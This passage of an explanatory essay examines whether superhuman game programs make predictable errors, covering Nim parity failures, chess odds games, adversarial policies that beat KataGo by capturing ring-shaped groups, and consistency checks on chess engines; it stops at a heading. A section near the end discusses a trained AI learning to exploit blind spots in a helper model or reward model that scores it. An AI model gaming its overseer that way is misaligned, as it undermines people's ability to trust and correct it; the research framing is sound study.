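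AlphaZero's training method can even fail at a game with a simple, known solution. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To play perfectly, write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against best play. Otherwise they can win by making every column even. Here is a game with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

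| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The eights and ones columns are odd, and taking the whole heap of nine makes both even. The rule depends on parity, meaning whether a number is odd or even.

In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. With five heaps, the value network classified positions as winning or losing with about 90% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to a little over 60% with six heaps and close to chance with seven. The seven-heap starting position has three winning moves, and the program identified none of them after more than four million simulations.

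Parity is hard to learn because it offers no partial clues. In chess, an extra queen is a good sign in almost any position, so a network can learn that first and refine it later. In Nim, a player who can't see one heap may have no idea who is winning, and adding or removing a single counter can change who is winning. Self-play makes this worse. The early games are nearly random, so many of their results mislabel the positions, and a modest share of wrong labels is enough to stop a network from learning parity. The network then gives the search no useful guidance, so the search can't produce better training examples.

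Even the five-heap program had large gaps in its play. In a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move was to take seven from the last heap. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Four million simulations did not correct the error, because the search rarely tries moves to which the network gives a very low probability.

Zhou and Riis ran two controls on the five-heap game. In the first, they replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position, so no general rule is required. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. In the second, they changed the rules so that each player owned particular heaps, which made parity irrelevant. The program then learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training.

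These controls support the parity explanation, at least on a small board. But the programs had small networks and used at most 100 simulations per move, compared with 800 in AlphaZero's training. Zhou and Riis don't claim that the method can never master Nim. Riis later gave the network the previous position as well as the current one. According to *NIM*, an online demonstration, the network can then learn to restore the even columns from the change between the two positions.

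That remedy didn't work for Chomp, a related game in which players bite rectangular pieces out of a grid and try to avoid a poisoned corner. Kong and colleagues found that extra positions didn't improve their program on the larger rectangular boards, but training it partly on a solver's answers did. It then played 60 out of 60 games perfectly on a 10-by-11 board, though it chose a correct move in only 29 of 35 positions produced by random play.

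Zhou and Riis distinguish between a champion, who gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering toward familiar positions, and an expert, who finds the best move in every position that can arise. AlphaZero's training rewards the champion's skill. The Nim programs aren't superhuman, since anyone who knows the parity rule can beat them, so they don't refute the claim that superhuman players make no foreseeable errors. But they show that a person can sometimes predict from the training method which patterns a program will fail to learn. Weak players have also found a way to exploit gaps in superhuman Go programs.

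### What an extra queen is worth

Another common claim is that a sufficiently superior mind will win even with far fewer resources. Writers on AI risk sometimes compare humanity to an amateur who should expect to lose to a chess grandmaster. In that comparison, both players start with the same pieces, but chess players have long used odds, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces.

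An amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100 played odds games against full-strength Stockfish 14 on the website Lichess. Applying the Elo formula to the win rates gives a rough estimate of how strong a player would have to be to do as well with equal material.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | Games | Amateur's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | 10 | 90% | about 3,930 |
| two bishops | at least 4 | about 50% | about 3,550 |
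| rook | about 50 | 2% | about 2,870 |

With only a knight's advantage, the amateur lost a few games badly and gave up.

The amateur won the queen games by avoiding wild tactics and exchanging pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three, the amateur began with 39 points against 30. After both sides exchanged their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, which raised the amateur's advantage from 30% to 50%. The exchanges also left Stockfish fewer ways to set up tactics. Starting a rook ahead helped the amateur less than starting two bishops ahead, although the point values are similar, because a rook starts in a corner and usually joins the game late. By then Stockfish had often won back much of the material.

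The samples are small. Nine wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. In the rook games, the amateur needed about 20 attempts to draw and another 30 to win, and improved along the way, so the 2% figure is only a rough guess. But the queen games still refute the idea that superior skill at chess always beats superior material.

A related argument is that superintelligence is not omnipotence. Its proponent points out that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had used for centuries, found no secret shortcut to winning, and mostly plays moves that experts can understand. He estimates that AlphaZero's rating is 3,500 and that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Without its queen, AlphaZero should then play at about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should score more than 99% against it. He expects a superintelligence to work within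 the same physical constraints as people, for example by improving known fusion power designs through simulation and experiment rather than producing a perfect design at once.

The calculation treats the value of a pawn as constant, but it varies with the players' strength. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman estimates that a knight is worth roughly 1,000 rating points when the player receiving it is around international master level. When he gave a knight to his own students, he broke even against those rated about 600 points below him. Among average eight-year-olds, he thinks a knight is worth about 50 points. Weak players get less out of an advantage because they soon lose pieces of their own.

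Kaufman's reasoning implies that a queen should be worth fewer Elo points to an 1,100-rated amateur than to a grandmaster. But it seemed to be worth about 2,800 points in the games against Stockfish. Either the Elo scale is unreliable across such a large rating gap, or Stockfish plays badly when giving odds.

### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish is probably bad at giving odds, because its search assumes that the opponent will make the best replies. As an example with invented numbers, suppose it is losing to an amateur and has two options. One delays checkmate for 30 moves, but the amateur will find nearly all the right replies. The other loses in ten moves against best play, but sets a trap that the amateur will fall into 40% of the time. Stockfish will choose the longer defence, although the trap gives it a much better chance of winning. In losing endgames, it sometimes moves its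 king away from the action to postpone checkmate, which makes it easier for a human opponent to win.

A strong player who expects mistakes can overcome a larger deficit. Grandmaster Aman Hambleton reached a 2,100 rating on Chess.com while deliberately giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game. He avoided exchanges, kept the position complicated and used time pressure. The games were fast, and his opponents' advantage was worth less than a full queen because he got a pawn and usually displaced their king. Even so, he beat many players stronger than the amateur in the Stockfish experiment.

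The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero have built programs for odds games. In late 2024 they announced a match in which grandmaster Awonder Liang would start a knight ahead, and then a slower match against grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also put a program on Lichess that anyone could play, choosing which pieces it would start without. Komodo, an ordinary engine, had earlier given a grandmaster a knight, and the grandmaster scored 80%.

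Training for the handicap should help a great deal, because the program can learn which positions lead human opponents to make mistakes. The amateur's games with Stockfish therefore give only a lower limit on what a superhuman player could do without its queen. Measuring how much the training helps would require the same grandmasters to play both Leela's odds program and an ordinary engine, with the same handicap and time limit.

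### Whether skill fits on one scale

Elo assumes that a single number per player is enough to predict results. If A scores 64% against B and B scores 64% against C, the formula predicts that A will score 76% against C. This assumption fails badly for three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively. If each pair plays equally often, all three earn the same rating, so the formula predicts an even score for every pair, but one player in each pair always wins.

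In his 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky defends a qualified version of the idea that chess skill fits on a single scale. His character Tessa, arguing with a chess player named Mr. Humman, admits that a single line of Elo scores is a simplification, because a player may be better in some positions and worse in others. She pictures these differences as many small arrows that mostly point the same way. One player is still stronger when the differences are averaged over the positions likely to come up between the two. She complains that Mr. Humman keeps citing complications to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, without checking whether they change it.

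apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, continues the story with an alien who points out that the best move can depend on the opponent. An elite player may prepare an opening that costs a third of a pawn by an engine's evaluation, because the opponent won't know how to answer it. A player also doesn't need to be good at every opening, only at the ones they choose and the ones an opponent can force on them. Tessa's average therefore misses part of what makes a player strong.

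This doesn't make Mr. Humman right, and apriiori agrees that Elo works most of the time. Large rating gaps among human players predict who will win. But an opponent who studies one particular program differs from the opponents who produced its rating. If an engine always plays the same move in the same position, someone could in principle memorise a line that beats it every time, unless the engine is good enough to draw against perfect play, and apriiori doubts that any engine is.

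### Do richer games reward skill more?

Defenders of the original claim reply that chess is too simple. Anyone can learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses, even against an infinitely intelligent opponent. Chess has more positions and gives a strong player more to discover, but its rules still limit what skill can achieve. The real world allows vastly more actions than chess. On this view, people are like small children playing their third game of chess, and a smarter opponent could find options that nobody has imagined.

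A smarter opponent could also hide, make allies or gather resources until it had the advantage, whereas Stockfish has to play from whatever position it gets, even one without a queen. The sceptics answer that people might discover a hostile AI before it has done any of this, while it still depends on them for electricity and computers.

A large set of possible actions doesn't guarantee a large reward for skill. The weather is enormously complicated, but tiny measurement errors soon ruin any forecast, so a brilliant forecaster may do hardly better than an average one at predicting the weather on a particular day a year from now. Real plans also need room for error, which resources can provide. Someone with little information and few ways to act may be unable to use their extra intelligence, at least at first.

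The argument depends on how large an advantage in resources offsets a given gap in skill, which neither side has measured outside a few chess games. One could start by pairing players separated by the same Elo gap in checkers, chess, Go and a strategy game with hidden information, then finding the handicap that makes each contest even. If richer games required a larger handicap, as a share of the starting resources, that would support the reply about richness. The players would need to train with the handicap, or the results would partly reflect how poorly they play when giving odds.

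## Superhuman Go programs that amateurs can beat

In 2022 a team trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program loses to novices, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo. One member of the team, an amateur player, studied those games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes both results. They test the claim about foreseeable errors far more directly than any match score does.

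In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties left comes off the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

### Training against a single opponent

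Wang and colleagues kept most of AlphaZero's training method but changed the opponent. Their program, the adversary, plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would teach it to imitate KataGo. This method, which they call victim-play, produces an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular opponent. The team could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights, so anyone who can run a copy of a program could attack it this way.

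The adversary also uses a modified tree search. AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's replies with its own network, while the adversary's search draws them from KataGo's policy network. Suppose a move wins if KataGo replies at point A and loses if it replies at point B, and KataGo's network gives A a probability of 90%. An ordinary search would soon find B and reject the move, but the adversary's search would estimate about a 90% chance of winning and play it.

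This treats KataGo as a player that never looks ahead. A more accurate version simulates KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns, but that multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget. The simpler version was good enough for most of the experiments.

An untrained adversary would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so the team first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. Each time the adversary won often enough, they matched it against a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

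### Passing too early

The first attack depends on how computers score a game. When people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are hopeless and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules, which researchers use for computer Go, skip this step. A player can then lose a large territory because of a few stray enemy stones, even though any human opponent would have conceded the territory.

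The adversary secures one corner and leaves some stones scattered in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo's network, playing without search, passes while those stones are still on the board. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game, and wins on points. It won 99.9% of its games against this version of KataGo, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo used.

KataGo lost under the rules it had trained on most often, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play. Both facts count against the suspicion, held by some people, that KataGo was only following human etiquette.

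The passing attack is still weak evidence about superhuman play. Without search, KataGo is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. When KataGo searched with eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, though it was 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search. The team patched KataGo so that it could not pass while a pass might still change the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

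### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues next trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. For a while it made no progress. The team considered cancelling the run but let it continue because they had idle processors, and a few days later the adversary started to win.

The new adversary places a small group inside KataGo's territory, with just enough room to survive. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. The adversary then loosely surrounds the ring from outside and starts filling in its liberties. A human player would see the danger and save the ring, for example by capturing the small group. KataGo plays elsewhere, often making the slack moves typical of a program that is far ahead. For most of the game, its estimate of its own winning chances stays above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

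The results below are for KataGo's strongest network at the time, without the patch. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits is about 17,000 times as many as the adversary used, and takes more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. The last row is based on only fifty games, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. More search helps KataGo, but not enough to make it safe at any practical speed.

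The training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's, based on Wang and colleagues' estimate for KataGo, or about 10% based on a later, higher estimate for KataGo.

These win rates also put lower limits on KataGo's exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent could gain. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. An opponent that wins 97.3% of games gains 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 per game. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1, so by this measure KataGo is almost as exploitable, even though no human can beat it in an ordinary even game.

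Timbers and colleagues independently had the same idea of training a player against a fixed opponent and using how much it wins to estimate the opponent's exploitability, a method they call approximate best response. Their player won 90% of its games against a copy of AlphaZero without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits this copy was at least as strong as a top-200 professional, so it may not have been superhuman, whereas KataGo at ten million visits clearly is.

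### Winning by hand

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records. Playing under normal conditions on an online server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 search visits per move.

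*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer with a recipe for the attack, warns that most readers couldn't carry it out, because it takes solid Go skills. It rates Pelrine as roughly equal to an international master in chess. But other players, who knew the plan beforehand, have since reproduced the attack against several programs, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

The adversary itself transfers less well to other programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, with its search still modelling both opponents as KataGo. An ordinary player of its strength could not achieve even these low rates. The adversary loses to a member of the team who calls himself a weak amateur. In the discussion under the explainer, he points out that scoring 3.5% against the world's top human would normally put a player among the best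 250 in the world.

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. The Elo formula can't describe this cycle. The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo would place it about 620 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs would place it thousands of points below. Some researchers had argued that such cycles fade as players of a real game improve, since stronger players beat weaker ones more reliably. That may well be true in ordinary play, but the cycles reappeared as soon as someone trained a player to look for one.

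### Why the program miscounts

David Wu, who created KataGo, offered an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points on the board, and information about a distant stone has to travel through many layers. Wu thinks the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals along the connected stones.

If five stones form a line from west to east and each touches one liberty that no other stone touches, counting one liberty per stone from either end gives 5 at the other end. The total can also be found at the middle stone by adding the 2 liberties counted from the west, the 2 from the east and the stone's own 1. The method works for any group that branches like a tree.

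In a ring, a running total of liberties keeps going around and adds the same liberties on each lap. After three laps, a ring with three liberties left appears to have nine. On this account, KataGo evaluates the ring as safe when it is close to capture. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, don't cause this error because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

A method that handled large rings would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted. That would use more of the network and be harder to learn, and self-play offers little reward for it. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case occurs only once every few years and is reported in the Go news.

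Self-play also leaves the flaw unpunished when a vulnerable ring does appear. The opponent is a copy of the same network and makes the same evaluation error, so its evaluation gives no reason to attack.

The explainer argues that miscounting is probably not the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supports his view, because the errors appear when there is a large ring and usually disappear when he edits the position to cut the ring, even if the group in the middle remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions differing by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. KataGo's internal activity was similar in both until layer 26, where a few channels diverged sharply.

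Wu was over 70% confident that the combination of convolution and scarce data is the main reason for the flaw. Later experiments have made convolution a less likely cause.

### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions that already had rings on the board. Within months the original adversary could hardly win, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the updated networks, the adversary won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

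Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether a more serious effort would work. They first attacked networks from December 2023 and May 2024. These had trained for much longer on ring positions, which by then made up a few tenths of a percent of self-play games.

For their second defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. Games against the adversary made up 18% of KataGo's training. With a modest search, each new KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with. The final version was somewhat worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the 2022 network.

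The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they rated it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals.

Adversaries trained against the final version of each defence got these results:

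| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style program's visits | Win rate | Attacker's training compute, as share of target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ring positions, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| ring positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| nine rounds | last adversary of the arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| nine rounds | last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
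| nine rounds | new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| nine rounds | new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was new. It exploits a rule, used in most versions of Go, that forbids moves recreating an earlier board position. The adversary sets up a spot where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because that would repeat a position. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a marker for moves the rule forbids.

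All the other attacks in the table capture rings of stones. The rings differ in size and in the stones inside them, but these differences hardly matter to a human defender. Wu warns against reading much into which variant an adversary finds. There are a huge number of possible fights around a ring, and an adversary has little reason to keep searching once it finds one that works.

The transformer result is the hardest for Wu's theory to explain, since a transformer doesn't rely on passing information from neighbour to neighbour. The original adversary, which wasn't trained against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. The high compute share in the last row is less significant than it looks, because the transformer had a short training run and most of the attacker's total went into the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause,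 though a deeper transformer might do better. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against its equal may settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings, and further self-play may never correct it.

The repairs did increase the computing needed for attacks, and the new adversary in the arms race won almost no games at 4,096 visits. Training against any fixed attack also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program.

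They also give a useful definition of "superhuman in the worst case". A program is human-robust if an all-knowing observer could find no decision that a person of ordinary skill, without hindsight, would reliably and deliberately make much better than the program. KataGo is superhuman on average but fails this test badly, because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time, usually by capturing the group in the middle of the ring before it is too late.

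### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has improved considerably since those experiments. A much larger network, announced on its website in April 2026, later became KataGo's strongest reliably rated one. By August, KataGo also had a transformer version. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, though AI Sensei sells Go analysis and has an interest in saying so.

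Neither announcement mentions a test against ring attacks, so it isn't known whether the 2026 networks are vulnerable. The ratings on KataGo's website can't show this, because they come from KataGo's networks playing each other, and a weakness that all the networks share wouldn't lower any of their ratings. The record of earlier repairs suggests that a newly trained adversary would find a weakness, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was small.

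In July 2026, KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human, in a public test of its strength in normal play. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap himself because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). He lost the first game and won the other two. Some analysts had thought he would need six stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

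Shin, the best player in the world, won by playing good Go after months of studying KataGo, but he still wanted a two-stone head start. Pelrine had beaten an earlier KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. The two matches used different networks and conditions, but the eleven-stone gap shows that the program's average strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

Shin also noticed that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind, much like Stockfish in its odds games.

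### Does the efficiency claim survive?

In 2022 and 2023, KataGo repeatedly mishandled rings in ways people had predicted, and it lost games as a result. An efficient agent doesn't make such predictable errors. A program can therefore be far stronger than every human and still be inefficient relative to an amateur. The Arbital commenter who thought that superhuman play requires efficiency was wrong, at least about Go.

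Adam Gleave, who managed the project, recalls that about half the people he spoke to beforehand told him he was extremely unlikely to find such a flaw, while the other half said that flaws like this obviously existed and weren't worth demonstrating. Both groups were usually very confident. The result should have changed the first group's minds a great deal. Gleave himself had thought a flaw likely but wasn't sure anyone could find it, and he came away believing that greater capability improves robustness less than he had supposed.

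Yudkowsky also deserves some credit for his second thoughts after AlphaGo's loss. KataGo became much stronger than AlphaGo and was still "superhuman with bugs".

Four replies are open to a defender of the original claim.

**A program found KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups.** People had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. Relative to unaided humans, KataGo might have looked efficient for years. A commenter under the explainer argues that if someone prepares with a computer for a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, finds a refutation of his favourite opening and wins with it, the win is still theirs. Another commenter objects that querying a simulated Carlsen millions of times is a borderline case.

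The objection is reasonable as a point about who deserves credit for the win, but Pelrine could predict the error, and that is enough to show that the program was not efficient. The objection does support a narrower claim, that people are unlikely to spot such flaws by watching. But anyone who relies on a powerful system having no foreseeable errors should expect other people to use computers to search for them.

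**A better reply is that the victim couldn't learn from its losses.** KataGo's weights were frozen, so it lost to the same strategy a thousand times, while a human would have become suspicious after one or two games. The Arbital page's argument for efficiency assumes an agent that corrects any bias it knows about, which KataGo couldn't do during a match.

With each repair, KataGo quickly learned to defeat the old attack but remained open to new ones. However, the new adversaries trained only against frozen versions of it. Nobody has tested a KataGo that keeps learning while the adversary does, although Tseng and colleagues suggest trying it. If the claim applies only to systems that learn from their defeats, it also excludes the chess engines that Yudkowsky offered as examples, since Stockfish doesn't learn between moves either.

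**Rare positions exert little pressure.** This is probably true and explains much of what happened. But it concedes a lot, because if optimization leaves errors wherever training seldom goes, people can sometimes predict those errors from the training method, as with Nim. An opponent can also steer the system into such positions on purpose, so that they are no longer rare. Rarity can't be the only cause either, because rings weren't rare in the nine-round arms race, where almost a fifth of the games were against an adversary that built them.

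**Efficiency is by definition relative to what the observer knows.** Someone who has never heard of the ring attack can't predict KataGo's error, so KataGo is efficient relative to that person. A short explanation of the attack makes it inefficient relative to them, though its code hasn't changed. If nobody can currently name a flaw in a program, that is weak evidence that it doesn't have one.

In an ordinary game, a KataGo move that looks like a mistake is still poor evidence that the program will lose. In the first game of his match, Shin was surprised by an odd-looking opening move, which he later judged to be a mistake of about one point. But the move also made a month of preparation useless, and he lost. The prediction that KataGo would mishandle a ring came from a tested plan, not from a general impression that the program had played badly.

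### Programs that supervise other programs

The team behind the attack saw a similar risk in many proposals for making advanced AI safe, which use a helper AI to score the behaviour of the main one. The main system trains to get high scores from the helper, much as the adversary trained to beat KataGo. If the helper has a blind spot, the main system may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task.

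Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the lack of robustness was notable but doubted that it causes serious problems for this kind of training. His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. The system may find answers that fool the reward model. People then give those answers low ratings, the reward model learns from the correction, and training continues. On this view, blind spots make training more expensive, because developers need more human ratings, but they aren't disastrous. He thought a similar argument would apply to more elaborate schemes in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems.

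Gleave mostly accepted this for the simple case, but said the resources needed could still be very large, perhaps growing exponentially with the difficulty of the task, whereas with a robust helper they would grow linearly. He was more worried about tasks too complex for people to judge, because people can't correct the helper if they can't tell that an answer has fooled it. He conceded that a helper might learn to answer "I don't know" in suspicious cases, though detecting those cases is an unsolved problem.

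The later Go experiments give both Greenblatt and Gleave some support. As Greenblatt would expect, a little training on a known attack stopped it from working every time. But attacks still succeeded after nine rounds of these fixes, and the fixes are unusually easy to make in Go because the rules establish who won every game, which gives the training a reliable correction. Gleave's worry concerns tasks without that correction, and the Go results can't show how badly a helper would do on them.

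## Whether strong programs judge consistently

KataGo's trouble with rings is weak evidence about coherence, because a program could misjudge a ring the same way on every rotated or mirrored board.

Nobody can grade a superhuman chess program's evaluation of most positions, because the program evaluates them better than anyone available. But sometimes the rules guarantee that two positions have the same value. If the program evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Software engineers call this kind of check metamorphic testing.

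### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general form of such a test. If some inputs stand in a relation $P$, the program's outputs $f$ must stand in a relation $Q$:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

For a mirrored board, $P$ means that $x_2$ is the mirror image of $x_1$, and $Q$ means that the two evaluations are equal or nearly equal. The team ran four checks on Leela Chess Zero, with 400 search simulations per position.

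- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
- Board transformations: without pawns or castling, a chessboard has no direction, so rotating or reflecting it changes nothing.
- Position mirroring: if White and Black swap setups, the player to move faces the same problem with the other colour.
- Recommended moves: playing the move that Leela rates best should leave the evaluation about the same.

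Positions without pawns are rare in real games, so the team generated them randomly. The other checks used middlegame positions from master games. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The table gives the share of positions in which two evaluations that should match differed by more than the stated amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
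| board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Disagreements are common but rarely large. The first row looks worst partly because the team compared each board with several rotations and reflections and kept the largest difference. In the two checks that involve playing a move, the second search also starts one move later, so it can reach positions further ahead.

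In one of the worst cases, a position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

### What a bettor could gain

Suppose Leela evaluates a position at 0.70 and its mirror image at 0.45. For simplicity, these numbers are chances of winning, and there are no draws. A bookmaker who trusts Leela buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if the player to move wins, at $0.70 for the first position and $0.45 for its mirror image.

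Two screens show the same game, one of them mirrored, and a bookmaker trades tickets that pay a dollar if a certain player wins. A bettor sells the bookmaker a ticket for 70 cents on the first screen and buys one for 45 cents on the second. The bettor keeps 25 cents whatever the result, because the payouts on the two tickets cancel.

If the two boards belong to separate games, the bettor can lose money on a particular pair, because the first player might win while the second loses. But if both players have the same chance $p$ of winning, the average profit is

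$$(0.70 - p) + (p - 0.45) = 0.25$$

whatever $p$ is. The bettor doesn't need to know $p$, or how to play chess. A gap of 0.25 here is a gap of 0.5 on Leela's own scale, so about one in 1,100 of the pawnless positions would offer at least this much profit.

Leela usually loses less than the bettor gains. If the position is really worth 0.60 and Leela correctly evaluates an alternative at 0.55, it loses 0.05 by choosing the alternative on the mirrored board. If the alternative were worth only 0.40, Leela would enter the position on both boards and lose nothing from the inconsistency.

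### More search helps, slowly

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. Without lookahead, 11.2% of evaluations changed by more than 0.25. With 400 simulations, the share was 0.2%, and with 3,200 it was 0.03%. Across the thresholds they compared, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

A chess player commenting on the team's post, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, doubted that Leela was superhuman with so little search. The team cited a rough estimate that a 2021 version would have a human rating of about 3,000 with 100 simulations and 3,300 with 1,000. The commenter then agreed that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with hundreds of simulations. But he had also tested one of the mirrored examples, and Leela found the winning move on both boards after about 12,000 simulations,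 which took a few seconds on his computer.

A deliberate search for inconsistencies finds more of them than random sampling does. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm that started with 1,000 random positions, kept those with the largest inconsistencies, and combined and altered them over 20 generations. With 1,600 simulations per position, it found differences above 0.75 in about 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling.

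Stockfish failed the same checks, often by larger margins. When it used its neural network, its evaluations of mirrored positions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.9% of cases. Its scale exaggerates these differences, since Stockfish reports a 100% chance of winning when a win is only very likely.

A later study found Stockfish largely consistent on positions from real games when it searched far enough ahead. In 2023, Méndez and colleagues had reported widespread inconsistencies, using more than 40,000 positions according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025). Many of the positions were random or composed, and Stockfish looked only ten half-moves ahead. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those results and then varied the conditions. Looking 20 half-moves ahead didn't help on the original positions, and tests with mirrored boards failed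 more often. On 21,000 positions from real games, however, that depth almost eliminated differences of more than 0.3 pawns between Stockfish's evaluations of a board and its mirror image.

Exceptions remained. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns at that depth, but gave the equivalent side 2.17 on the mirrored board. The two evaluations converged after depth 25.

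Martin and colleagues traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish lists the legal moves. Reflecting the board changes that order, so the search explores different lines before it stops. They call this a feature of the search, not a bug. It is still an inconsistency, but deeper search tends to remove it. For each position in a sample of 200 realistic ones, they found a depth beyond which the evaluations agreed. They limited each search to 15 minutes, so the evaluations could still disagree at greater depths. A search that reached the end of every possible game would have to be consistent.

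### Meaningless stones in Go

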